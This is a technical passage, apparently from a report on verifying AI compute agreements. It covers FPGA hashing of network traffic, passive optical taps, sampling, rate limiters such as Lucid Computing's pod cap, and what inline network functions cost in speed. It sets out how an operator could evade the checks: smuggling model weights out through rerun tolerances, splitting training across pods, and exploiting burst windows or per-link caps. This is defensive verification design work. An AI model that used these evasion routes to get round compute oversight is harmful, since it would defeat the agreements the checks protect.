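| 4,096 bytes | Not stated separately | AES-GMAC with 16 threads, SipHash with 32 |
| 9,000 bytes | Essentially 400 Gb/s | All, including BLAKE3 |

For small packets, most of the work was receiving each packet and starting a new hash. Adding threads beyond the 32 physical cores made this worse, because two threads shared a core while each still received its full share of packets, so their queues overflowed and the server lost packets. Removing headers before hashing made little difference at any packet size.

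The server can therefore fingerprint one direction of a 400 Gb/s link that carries large packets, but a prover could overwhelm it with small ones. RoCE packets with a 1,024-byte payload fall between the 512-byte and 1,500-byte sizes tested, so it is uncertain whether the server could keep up on networks that use ordinary packet sizes. A ring all-reduce could also slow the fingerprinting because it loads the cores less evenly than the test traffic did.

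The hashing server is too expensive to use for most of the fabric. A GPU server with eight network cards would need eight hashing servers for one direction of its traffic. Amodo Design considers this unlikely to be acceptable for schemes with more than 10,000 links.

Amodo Design thinks a DPU with 32 to 64 cores might do better. BlueField-4 has 64 cores, but at 800 Gb/s they provide only about 1.1 cycles per byte in total. The AMD server used about 1.2 cycles per byte for AES-GMAC at its best packet size, assuming all 16 threads ran at the listed 3.8 GHz. The two processors may need different numbers of cycles for the same work, so only a test on BlueField-4 would show whether it can hash one direction of its link.

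### Hashing in an FPGA

An FPGA can hash data as it arrives, without first storing it in main memory. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the hardware needed to do this at 400 Gb/s. A published SHA-3 circuit processes about 34 Gb/s and uses roughly 5,500 lookup tables, the small blocks that make up an FPGA's logic. Twelve copies would handle about 410 Gb/s and take up 13% of a Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000. Reading the packet headers would take up another 5–10%, for a total under 25%.

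This estimate combines figures from separate designs, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of the complete device. Twelve SHA-3 circuits taking turns would be just fast enough for large packets. SHA-3 with a 256-bit output processes data in blocks of 136 bytes, and one circuit needs about 32 ns per block. A 4,096-byte payload takes 31 blocks, or 0.99 µs, so twelve circuits would finish a packet every 83 ns, while a new packet arrives every 84 ns.

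Small packets need more circuits because even a tiny payload takes up a whole block. Twelve circuits can process about 375 million blocks a second, but a link full of minimum-size frames delivers 595 million packets a second. Twenty circuits would be enough and would still fit in about a fifth of the chip. An FPGA designer could therefore protect the meter against a flood of small packets, which Amodo Design's server couldn't handle.

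The estimate covers only logic, and getting the data into the chip may be harder. The KU15P's fastest serial inputs run at about 33 Gb/s, while a common type of 400 Gb/s optical link has four lanes of about 106 Gb/s each, so the device would need converter chips or a newer FPGA.

Stock exchanges already use FPGA equipment to capture and timestamp traffic. Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt network has 60 such devices, and Cankaya lists commercial cards that capture two 200 Gb/s links without loss. These products are evidence that an FPGA can record traffic at high speed, but Cankaya knows of none that hashes traffic the way a verifier needs.

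The gap is wider for AI training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of hardware for cryptographic proofs about AI, knew of no published design that fingerprints tensors as they cross the network. They consider FPGAs well suited to hashing and think they could take this work off the GPUs. Leaving it there can slow training. One system in their survey, which saves fingerprints of intermediate results during fine-tuning and later reruns samples in trusted hardware, slowed training by 11–36%.

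Wang proposes combining observations of traffic between servers with a training plan that the developer commits to in advance. Such a scheme needs a device that can fingerprint all the traffic on the fabric, or at least an unpredictable part of it.

### Splitting the light

A passive optical tap, which has no electronics, copies the traffic to the hashing device. It is made of two glass fibres fused so that a fixed share of the light passes from one to the other. It adds no processing delay, needs no power, and can be inspected by both sides under a microscope. An active tap receives and retransmits the signal, so it adds delay and can interrupt the link if it fails.

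A passive tap weakens the light that reaches the receiver. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), where a loss of 3 dB means half the light is gone. Each type of link has a loss budget, which is the total loss allowed between transmitter and receiver. For 400G-DR4, a common type of 400 Gb/s link, the budget can be as low as 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light.

Suppose such a link has four connections that lose 0.35 dB each and 100 metres of fibre that loses 0.04 dB, for a total loss of 1.44 dB. A tap that diverts 10% of the light adds a loss of 0.46 dB in theory and up to about 0.76 dB with its imperfections and splices. That leaves a margin of 0.5 dB, the lowest that Cankaya classes as marginal. Diverting 5% instead would reduce the loss by about 0.25 dB.

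Cankaya concludes that taps diverting 5% or 10% of the light are feasible on links between pods, which use single-mode fibre. Many links inside pods use multimode fibre, which is cheaper but has tighter light budgets. On those links, only a 5% tap with direct cabling would leave the live signal strong enough, and the diverted light would probably be too weak to read. Some links can also spare less light than average budgets suggest. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some receivers got much less light than most, and warns that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet.

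The monitor receives only the small share of light that the tap diverts, which may be too little to read. With a 10% tap on a 400G-DR4 link, a good receiver would have anywhere from 0.3 dB too little light to 2.7 dB to spare, depending on the transmitter. More sensitive receivers already in production would give a comfortable margin. An 800 Gb/s link with eight lanes runs each lane at the same speed, so the light in each lane is no harder to read. 1.6 Tb/s links use lanes twice as fast, which would probably need an amplifier.

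A weak copy can also produce false alarms. If the monitor misreads one bit that the real receiver reads correctly, an honest prover can't match the hash. The monitor should therefore check each packet's Ethernet checksum before hashing it and log damaged packets separately.

### Sampling the fabric

Passive taps solve the delay problem, but recording everything they copy would still take an enormous amount of equipment. Cankaya's example is a pod of 256 GPUs with 256 outgoing fibres at 400 Gb/s. Each fibre would have a tap, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA. The prover couldn't tell which link the FPGA was recording, so hidden traffic on any link would risk being recorded.

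The FPGA would record about 20 Gb/s, or 0.01% of the pod's traffic by Cankaya's count. A hidden job that sent 1 TB would leave about 100 MB in the sample on average. Training repeats its transfers thousands of times, so a long run would be very hard to keep out of the sample, but the sample would usually miss a single short burst on one link.

The prover can't save all its traffic in case the verifier samples it. Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled tensors. At 20 Gb/s, that is 216 TB a day for each pod. Cankaya and colleagues price hard drives at about €500 for 28 TB, so storing a year's samples would cost around €1.4 million, more than a tenth of the price of a $12 million pod. A practical scheme would have to take smaller samples or delete them after a few days. The alternative is to keep only hashes and have the prover regenerate the tensors exactly, which Cankaya considers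 more speculative.

The verifier also has to know what each captured tensor is. The prover could label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that the checking computers could rerun the right part of the calculation. The labels would be tiny compared with the tensors, and a false label would fail the check.

The tapping equipment for one pod would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the pod's price. This rises to around 1.5% of the data centre's cost if the operator has to replace multimode equipment. These estimates cover materials but not guarding the taps. Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. Equipping the world's AI data centres would take about 390,000 optical switches, and Cankaya cites a forecast that manufacturers will produce just over 50,000 a year by 2029.

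Taps on the storage network could complement the samples. Cankaya thinks a verifier could hash all storage traffic for 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's cost, because storage links are idle most of the time and several can share an FPGA. The hashes would cover the models that servers load and the checkpoints that training jobs save.

Passive taps don't work on copper links, because an electrical signal can't be split the way light can. A verifier could instead insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends the signal, and take a digital copy from it. Current retimers add about 60 ns per hop, which is small next to the 0.8 µs per message allowed in the earlier example. But standard retimers have no output for the copy, so their manufacturers would have to add one. Alternatively, the switch manufacturer could build a copying function into the switch chip. Cankaya expects either approach to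 take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

This matters more as copper-connected systems grow. Cankaya suggests that a future NVIDIA rack system with 576 GPUs could train a model at today's frontier without sending the traffic over any optical link. Google's pods, which can contain over 9,000 chips, are also hard to monitor because their fibres carry light in both directions at once, which makes passive taps impractical.

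### Capturing everything at the edge

North-south traffic is small enough to fingerprint completely. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs serving a language model at full capacity sends out 385,000 tokens a second. With 250 bytes of packaging around each token, that is 0.77 Gb/s. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. If the real traffic were 100 times greater, about 150 FPGAs could still hash it all. The equipment would cost $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the price of the data centre.

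Storage is manageable too. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs, with a separate packet and a 256-bit hash for every token. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data. Drives for the prover's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Hashing packets in groups would greatly reduce the amount of data the verifier has to store.

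Their Secure Gateway Device is an active tap for these links. It also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in parts of the traffic that the payload hashes don't cover. The device replaces header values the sender could have chosen freely, such as port numbers, with random ones. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so neither can use them to send a message. The device then holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes signals hidden in their timing. It hashes the payloads and sends the hashes to the verifier over a fibre with a passive splitter, which gives the prover a copy to check.

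The delay makes this design unsuitable for the AI fabric. Cankaya and colleagues discuss holding packets for 10 milliseconds, which a chatbot user wouldn't notice. In the earlier example of fully sharded training, the same delay on each of 38,100 successive messages would add more than six minutes to a six-second step.

Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, while separate research projects have rewritten headers and retimed packets at 100 Gb/s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes an ongoing pilot that uses network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs and recomputes the work. The pilot should provide some of the missing measurements.

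A complete record of external traffic also leaves room for cheating inside the data centre. The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work from getting out, but it can't detect the work itself. The prover could still hide information in the model's answers by exploiting the small differences allowed for in a rerun. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 busy GPUs. At that rate, the prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would close most of this gap, so the gateway depends on reproducibility, just as fingerprinting the fabric does.

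## Limiting or blocking traffic

Counts, classifications and fingerprints give a verifier evidence to examine afterwards, whereas a limiter has to sit inline and enforces the agreement as traffic flows.

### Refusing, pacing and dropping

The simplest control is to allow or block all traffic between two machines. On a RoCE network, an access rule in the card's embedded switch can do this by allowing packets between listed addresses and discarding all others. The switch already matches each packet against rules to find its destination, so the check adds little work. Two listed servers can still exchange as much data as the link can carry.

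A pacing gate, which network engineers call a shaper, holds packets back until they fit under a cap. A dropping gate, or policer, discards whatever exceeds the cap. Both usually work with a token bucket, a running total of how much data the gate will let through at that moment. The total grows at the capped rate *r* until it reaches a maximum *B*, the size of the bucket. After Δ*t* seconds,

tokens = min(*B*, previous tokens + *r* × Δ*t*)

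A packet of *L* bytes may pass if the bucket holds at least *L* tokens, and the gate then subtracts *L*. If the bucket holds fewer, a pacing gate makes the packet wait and a dropping gate discards it. The most data that can pass in any period of *T* seconds is

*B* + *r* × *T*

The rate therefore sets the long-run average, while the bucket size sets how much can pass in a single burst.

### Why RDMA traffic should wait at the sender

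If a card sends at 400 Gb/s through a gate that drops packets to enforce a 360 Gb/s cap, the gate has to discard one packet in ten. With go-back-N recovery and a 10 µs round trip, the earlier formula gives a useful throughput of about 8% of the link, or 31 Gb/s, so a cap meant to cut bandwidth by 10% cuts it by more than 90%. Resent packets reduce useful throughput further because they also use up tokens. DCQCN may not prevent this, because it slows a sender when a switch marks packets, and a gate that only drops packets adds no marks.

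An inline box that paces the traffic avoids the losses but has to buffer the excess. If data arrives at 400 Gb/s and leaves at 1 Gb/s, a 1 GB buffer fills in 20 milliseconds. After that, the box has to drop packets or send pause frames. It could instead mark packets early, so that the sender slows down before the buffer fills.

A network card can pace the data it sends without an extra buffer, because delayed data stays in GPU memory until the card fetches it. But the card can't hold back data that other machines send to it. To cap incoming traffic, the verifier has to control the sending cards or a switch further up the route.

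Dropping packets is less harmful for TCP, which carries most traffic between data centres and their users, because TCP responds to a lost packet by slowing down. Dropping also suits a connection that shouldn't exist, since the verifier has no reason to keep it running well.

### Rate limiters in current hardware

DCQCN gives each connection its own sending rate, so cards that support it already have circuits for pacing connections separately. Those circuits are poorly suited to capping total traffic. If 8,184 connections shared a 1 Gb/s cap equally, each would be limited to 122 kilobits per second, even when only a few had data to send. A verifier needs a limiter that all the connections share.

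The Linux driver for NVIDIA's cards can limit the total rate at which a virtual card (a share of the physical card that one customer or program uses) sends data. It can also set a combined limit for a group of virtual cards. It accepts limits only in whole megabits per second, which is precise enough for a 1 Gb/s cap but too coarse for the lowest caps in the verification literature, which are around 1 Mb/s.

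The embedded switch can attach a token bucket to a matching rule, much as it attaches a counter. The forum listing of 45,876 rules on a BlueField-3 suggests that rules won't run short, but it doesn't show how many of them could have rate limits.

NVIDIA's recent cards also offer programmable congestion control. A small program on the datapath accelerator runs when an event such as an acknowledgement or a congestion notification arrives, and it sets the connection's new rate. The card's circuits pace the packets, so the program never handles them. A verifier's program could follow the normal congestion rules but never set a rate above the cap. It would control only RDMA connections, so other traffic would need a separate limiter.

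No public test seems to have measured how closely any of these limiters keeps to its cap at 400 Gb/s. An error of 0.1% of link speed on a 400 Gb/s link is 400 Mb/s, or 40% of a 1 Gb/s cap, so it matters whether a vendor states the error as a percentage of link speed or of the cap. The two sides also have to agree which bytes to count. On minimum-size frames, two accurate limiters could differ by 31% if only one counted the start marker and the gap between packets.

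### Where the agreement allows training

In a cluster that is allowed to train declared models, the gate has to pass traffic at full line rate and act only when it detects a breach, such as a connection to an undeclared server. Access rules suit this because the hardware can check them without sending packets to software.

If a simple rule isn't enough to recognise a breach, software can again check a connection once and leave the rest to hardware. *An AI firewall where the CPU never touches a packet*, a blog post by the software company CodiLime, suggests this for blocking network attacks. However, a full 400 Gb/s link would carry 50 GB for every second the software took to decide.

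A verifier might also want to cap the total communication of a permitted job, for example to keep it to its declared size. The bucket then has to be large enough for the job's bursts. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each card sends about 6 GB every 6.2 seconds, so a cap of 2 GB/s is about twice the average rate. With a 6 GB bucket, the burst passes at full speed in 0.12 seconds and the bucket refills before the next one. With a 100 MB bucket, the same burst takes about 3 seconds, and each step would take nearly 50% longer if computation hid none of that delay.

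### Where the agreement allows only inference

A cap for inference is so far below line rate that processing speed is no longer a problem. At 1 Gb/s, a packet with a 4,096-byte payload arrives every 33 µs. Even if every frame were the minimum size, a single BlueField-3 Arm core would have about 1,400 cycles for each one. Software filters already run on these cores. *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs* (Haryachyy, 2026) describes one that applies access rules. The port facing the servers should also be slow, because a limiter on a 400 Gb/s port could still receive up to 595 million minimum-size packets a second.

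A hard limit applies to every packet, so it catches short bursts that a rate alert like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin used can miss between readings.

Choosing the cap is harder. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default of 1–10 Mb/s between servers, which the two sides could raise if the prover showed that its inference needed more. They found in a small experiment that a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) would stop a training run from finishing in a reasonable time.

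*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on verification methods, proposes a cap of only 100 kB/s for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100 GPUs. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in late 2025 on roughly 3 million H100 equivalents, from which the essay calculates an average input of about 20 kB/s per rack, a fifth of the cap. However, this average covers all of Google's chips, including any that were idle or training, so a rack serving users at full capacity would receive much more.

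Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) bases its traffic cap on the busiest pod the operator might run. The company estimates that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs can process at most 450,000 input tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5–6 MB/s with a generous allowance for packaging. Image-heavy requests could need 30–60 MB/s. The cap is 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute, which is at least twice the heaviest legitimate load the company modelled.

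| Proposal | Cap | Applies to | Time for a 6 TB model to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | 100 kB/s | A rack of about 100 H100 equivalents | 23 months |
| Scher and Thiergart's low setting | 125 kB/s | A pod of 128 H100s | 18 months |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit | 1 MB/s | A server with two A100s | 69 days |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | A pod of 72 GB200s | 13 hours |

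These caps differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mostly because the proposals were designed to permit different workloads. Lowering the cap on Lucid Computing's pod from 125 MB/s to about 10 MB/s would make large-scale training 12 times harder. An operator who served only text could accept the lower cap, but one whose customers upload images couldn't.

### Lucid Computing's design

Nobody has built this design or tried to attack it yet, although Lucid Computing says it is working on a proof of concept. The design's numbers come from an appendix that Claude, an AI research tool, generated. They help show what the design depends on, but are weaker evidence of how it would perform.

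The operator groups its GPUs into pods just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, in this case one with 6 trillion parameters. A limiter caps traffic on each pod's external link. Pods can't communicate directly with each other, and a router that both sides agreed on sends each incoming request to a random pod. Cameras and inspections are used to protect the cabling.

The design aims to stop the operator from secretly training a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters. Training needs memory for gradients and other working values as well as for the model itself. The appendix allows 8 bytes per parameter, or 480 TB in total, while a pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory. The model would therefore have to span 16 pods, each holding some of its layers. Every token of training text would send intermediate results through all 16 pods and then back again. The appendix estimates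 the multiple *I* by which the cost in GPU-hours would rise as

*I* ≥ *τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

- *τ* is the number of tokens a pod could train on each second without the cap (12,000).
- *S* is the number of pods the model spans (16), so each token crosses between pods 2 × 15 = 30 times.
- *b* is the data sent per token at each crossing (32,768 bytes, or 8,192 after fourfold compression).
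- *f* is the chance that the random router picks a pod with the right layers (1/16).
- *β* is the cap (125 million bytes a second).

With compression, this gives a slowdown of about 377 times. Lucid Computing rounds it down to "at least 350" and puts its central estimates at 1,000 to 10,000. At 377 times, a training run that normally takes 69 million GPU-hours would take about 26 billion, or four years on 720,000 GPUs. The calculation favours the cheater in several ways. For example, it assumes that communication and computation overlap perfectly and that nothing breaks down.

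The router accounts for a factor of 16 in the 377-fold increase in cost, because on average only one delivery in 16 reaches a useful pod. The cap alone would raise the cost about 24 times. The appendix gives a similar figure, about 25, for an operator who can choose which pods sit behind which router. It therefore recommends that auditors assign pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. It also gives a figure of about 140 if two further techniques, neither proven at this scale, both worked.

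The multiple also falls for smaller models. If the data sent per crossing doesn't change, the same formula gives a multiple of roughly 75 for a model only twice the permitted size. Lucid Computing makes no claim about models that fit inside one pod, or about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that bandwidth limits alone would not substantially slow reinforcement learning, because a cap that allows inference also allows most of that work. The essay says the limits would have to be combined with other checks, such as rerunning samples of the output or testing what the chips hold in memory.

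Most of the design's burden on honest operators would come from the router. It usually sends a conversation's next message to a different pod, so the request has to include the whole conversation and the new pod has to process it again. Any web search or code that the model requests has to run outside the pod, and the results have to return as a new request. Lucid Computing says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

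### Windows, buckets and bursts

A limit of 1 Gb/s averaged over a minute allows 7.5 GB, which a 400 Gb/s link can carry in 0.15 seconds. If the limiter starts a new total every minute, the operator can use one allowance at the end of a minute and the next at the start of the following one, sending 15 GB in 0.3 seconds.

The table shows how different bucket sizes would change the effect of the same 125 MB/s cap on a 400 Gb/s link.

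| Bucket size | Time at full link speed | Most data in any second | Most data in any minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 0.02 ms | 126 MB | 7.5 GB |
| 125 MB (one second's allowance) | 2.5 ms | 250 MB | 7.6 GB |
| 7.5 GB (one minute's allowance) | 0.15 s | 7.6 GB | 15 GB |
| 450 GB (one hour's allowance) | 9 s | 50 GB | 458 GB |

Bursts hardly affect the estimate for Lucid Computing's 60-trillion-parameter model, since training it would require sending far more data than the cap allows on average. They matter more for training methods that communicate rarely. If the bucket held an hour's allowance, servers could exchange 450 GB in 9 seconds and return to computing, whereas the same exchange would take an hour if it held only one second's allowance. Genuine inference seldom needs a large bucket. If users requested 100 MB of images at the same moment, a full bucket holding one second's allowance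 (125 MB) would let all the images through without delay. A small bucket with a separate arrangement for loading models therefore seems safer than one large enough for both inference and model loading.

### Covering every path

A cap has to apply to a pod's total traffic across all its links. If the verifier instead limited each of 18 links to 1 Gb/s, the pod could send 18 Gb/s, and Lucid Computing's estimated multiple would fall from 377 to about 21. The total has to include management and storage networks, as well as a DPU's own link when the GPUs use separate network cards. Lucid Computing proposes that inspectors open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

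The surest way to limit traffic on the fast links is to remove them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests unplugging the cables between racks and replacing them with connections that carry about 100 MB/s. A slow port can't exceed its speed whatever software is running, and an inspector can check it by looking. However, the operator could no longer switch quickly back to permitted training, as Scher and Thiergart's two-setting equipment would allow.

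Amodo's prototype instead puts a limiter close to the GPUs. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each server tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's GPUs. They treat its success as evidence that interconnect limits are practical, but they don't give the DPU model, link speed, cap or measured error. Amodo doesn't seem to have published its own account, and the Amodo Design hashing notebook doesn't cover the limiter. The prototype is therefore evidence that a DPU can limit a tray's traffic, but it doesn't show how precisely or at what speed.

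Limiting each tray separately means dividing the pod's allowance among the trays. If a 72-GPU pod has 18 trays of four GPUs, an even split of 1 Gb/s gives each tray 56 Mb/s. A tray that receives most of the pod's requests could reach its limit while the others use little of their share. To prevent this, the limiters would have to shift unused allowance between trays, or the verifier would have to accept a higher total.

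A limiter in a DPU is also only as trustworthy as whoever administers the DPU. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) explains how to run BlueField-3 in a mode that isolates customers who rent whole servers and prevents software on the server from changing the DPU's rules. This protects the data centre's operator from its customers, but under a verification agreement the operator is the party that might cheat. The verifier would need to control the DPU's administration, or at least have proof of which rules the DPU was running.

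### When the gate breaks

The two sides have to decide in advance whether a broken limiter should pass traffic or block it. A bypass tap can apply that choice automatically. It sends small test packets, called heartbeat packets, through the limiter and routes traffic around it if they stop coming back. *Is AI infrastructure developing a dangerous blind spot*, a blog post by the tap maker Garland Technology, mentions these packets.

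Blocking would be very expensive for a large training job, because one blocked card can stall all the others. If each limiter failed once in three years, a cluster with 1,024 of them would have about one failure a day. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart, each failure delays it by 45 minutes on average, or about 3% of the day. With 50,000 limiters, one would fail about every half hour, and the job would rarely reach its next checkpoint. Each stop would waste about 37,500 GPU-hours, worth $75,000–150,000 at Lucid Computing's figure of $2–4 per GPU-hour.

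A training cluster's limiters should pass traffic when they fail. The verifier should receive an alarm and rely on counters elsewhere until someone repairs the device. Traffic has to start flowing again before RDMA connections time out. An RDMA card waits 4.096 µs × 2*ⁿ* for an acknowledgement, where software chooses *n*, and retries at most seven times. With *n* = 20, each wait is 4.3 seconds, so a connection survives an interruption of up to about half a minute. The job stalls during that time but doesn't have to restart.

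Blocking traffic is much less disruptive for an inference pod, because the router can send requests to other pods. Letting traffic through unlimited is also more dangerous there, since a 400 Gb/s link could carry 180 TB in an hour. A compromise would be to use a 1 Gb/s cable as the bypass, so that if the limiter crashed, the pod would stay in service and the cap would still hold.

Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install a limiter it made itself, with the two in series on the same link. The link goes down twice as often if both limiters block traffic when they fail. But if each has its own bypass, the link stays up and the cap is lost only when both are broken at once, so the arrangement is good for reliability as well as trust.

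### False alarms

Loading a model is the most predictable false alarm. Under Lucid Computing's cap, a 6-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes 13 hours to load into a pod. The pod's 4 TB of fast storage can't hold a spare copy, so a power cut that wiped its memory would put it out of service for half a day. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes a fast channel that carries only declared models and doesn't count towards the cap. At 400 Gb/s, the same load would take two minutes. The verifier would have to keep the channel one-way and check the hash of everything sent through it.

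Checkpoints cause the same problem in clusters that are allowed to train. At 16 bytes per parameter, which Lucid Computing gives as the usual memory requirement for training, a 405-billion-parameter model has up to 6.5 TB to save. Split across 128 network cards, that is 51 GB each, which takes about one second to send at 400 Gb/s. With the 2 GB/s cap and 6 GB bucket from the earlier example, it would take about 22 seconds. A separate rule for traffic to the declared storage servers, with its own larger bucket, would prevent this delay.

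Other alarms will have no obvious cause. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't reveal whether a fault or an attempt to cheat produced it. The agreement could soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but it deters nobody if the prover can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end with a finding of either error or malice.

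A limiter could follow the same sequence, first raising an alarm, then slowing the suspicious connection, and blocking it only after an investigation. Limiting a training job in Scher and Thiergart's example to 1 Gb/s per card would lengthen each step from about 6 seconds to nearly a minute. Continued cheating would be slow, but the connections would stay open as long as the sending cards did the pacing. If the alarm proved false, the job could return to full speed without restarting.

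## Testing whether a meter slows training

Nobody seems to have published a test of a governance meter on a training job with 400 or 800 Gb/s links. Cankaya and colleagues present their gateway as a schematic design, Baker and colleagues call their network-tap procedure a sketch, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their monitor at 100 Gb/s without RDMA. But cloud companies run other functions inline on fast networks, and measurements of those functions give a first idea of how much metering might slow training.

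### What existing inline functions cost

Virtual switching is the feature most like counting and rule-based limiting, because the card matches every packet against a table of rules. Cloud companies use it to share one card among several customers. The card often also wraps each packet in a second set of headers, which gives each customer a private network over shared cables. This wrapping is called overlay encapsulation, and VXLAN is a common format for it.

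*Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of servers whose cards had two 200 Gb/s ports, reports measurements on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7. Virtual switching with VXLAN raised the latency of 8-byte messages by 7% and cut the bandwidth of 8 MB messages by 9%, apparently compared with a card without virtualisation. VXLAN adds 50 bytes to each packet, which is 1.2% of a RoCE packet with a 4,096-byte payload and 4.5% of one with a 1,024-byte payload, so the longer headers explain only part of the lost bandwidth. Counting should slow traffic less because it leaves packets unchanged, but a function that runs entirely in hardware can evidently still slow large transfers.

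Alibaba's engineers also found that RDMA latency was unusually high in one cluster because the card checked its rules for TCP traffic first, so RDMA packets waited longer for a match. Metering rules placed ahead of the RDMA rules could have the same effect. In tests of Stellar, Alibaba's replacement design, training on 256 GPUs ran at almost the same speed with and without virtualisation. This is weak evidence that a meter wouldn't slow training, because Stellar doesn't use the card's rules to steer RDMA traffic.

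The earlier connection-tracking figure of over 90% of line rate with 1 KB packets comes from a test in which NVIDIA compared its ConnectX-6 Dx with other companies' cards. NVIDIA did not compare it with the same card with tracking switched off, so the result doesn't show how much tracking slows the card. The largest test used 32 connections, although NVIDIA's article describes hundreds of thousands as normal in cloud data centres.

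Encryption has to process every byte, so it resembles fingerprinting more than counting. In *CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports getting 58 Gb/s from a 100 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx port with the card's IPsec hardware switched on and packets of up to 9,000 bytes. The user had hoped for 90 Gb/s. Throughput stayed the same with 4 to 32 processor cores, which suggests the card was the bottleneck. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* warns of a possible bandwidth limit for IPsec on this card and on BlueField-2 at 100 Gb/s and above, but the details are in release notes that customers have to request.

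Larger claims about IPsec hardware often use software encryption as the baseline. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which a BlueField card ran IPsec ten times faster than software. A card could achieve that and still slow the link considerably, so the relevant baseline for a meter is the same link with no meter.

Two other encryption methods are common in data centres. MACsec encrypts each Ethernet link separately, while PSP, a protocol from Google, encrypts individual connections. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to a packet, which lengthens a full-size RoCE packet by 0.8% but a packet carrying a 64-byte write by 20%. There seems to be no public test comparing RoCE at 400 Gb/s with and without either method.

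How much the same calculation slows traffic depends heavily on the hardware. Encrypting RDMA traffic on Heer and colleagues' 100 Gb/s FPGA card added 25 ns of delay, and the card still filled the link. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation in a Tofino switch, which has no encryption circuit. Every 16 bytes of payload needed ten trips through the switch's pipeline, so a 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560. Throughput peaked at 1.9 Gb/s, compared with 37.2 Gb/s for unencrypted RDMA.

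How much a meter slows training also depends on the job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines encryption on NVLink, where the overhead grows with the share of time that GPUs spend in collectives. The overhead of a meter that does an extra calculation on every byte could grow in the same way, so a test on a job that rarely communicates would underestimate the slowdown.

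Traffic mirroring would be useful for sampling and classifying, but published measurements of it are scarce. AMD (2025) claims its Salina DPU can mirror traffic at line rate but gives no packet size or result. Heer and colleagues say their card's 100 Gb/s packet recorder fully preserves performance, but they publish no comparison either.

Host-based networking moves routing from the switch into the DPU. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a test on two servers with BlueField-3 cards and 200 Gb/s ports. RDMA writes reached 231 Gb/s with 256 KB messages, presumably by using both ports, but only about 180 Gb/s with messages of 1 MB or more. A tiny read typically took 3.7 µs, but one in 100 took over 30 µs. NVIDIA didn't repeat the test with the service switched off, so it isn't clear whether the service caused the lower throughput or the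 slow reads.

| Function | Hardware and link speed | Baseline | Size | Result | Closest metering function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual switching with VXLAN | ConnectX-7, 2 × 200 Gb/s | Apparently no virtualisation | 8-byte and 8 MB messages | 7% more latency; 9% less bandwidth | Counting, limiting by rule |
| Connection tracking (vendor figure) | ConnectX-6 Dx, below 400 Gb/s | Other vendors' cards | 1 KB packets | Over 90% of line rate | Counting per connection |
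| IPsec (one user's report) | ConnectX-6 Dx, 100 Gb/s | The user's target of 90 Gb/s | Packets up to 9,000 bytes | 58 Gb/s | Fingerprinting |
| AES encryption | FPGA card, 100 Gb/s | Full link speed | Various | 25 ns added, link still full | Fingerprinting |
| AES encryption | Tofino switch, 40 Gb/s cards | Unencrypted RDMA, 37.2 Gb/s | 128-byte payloads | 1.9 Gb/s | Fingerprinting |
| Mirroring (vendor claim) | Salina DPU | None | Not stated | "Line rate" | Sampling, classifying |
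| Host-based networking (vendor figure) | BlueField-3, 200 Gb/s ports | None | 256 KB; 1 MB and above | 231 Gb/s; about 180 Gb/s | Inline rules on a DPU |

None of these sources reports how much the function changed the 99th-percentile latency, which matters a great deal for collectives.

### The acceptance test

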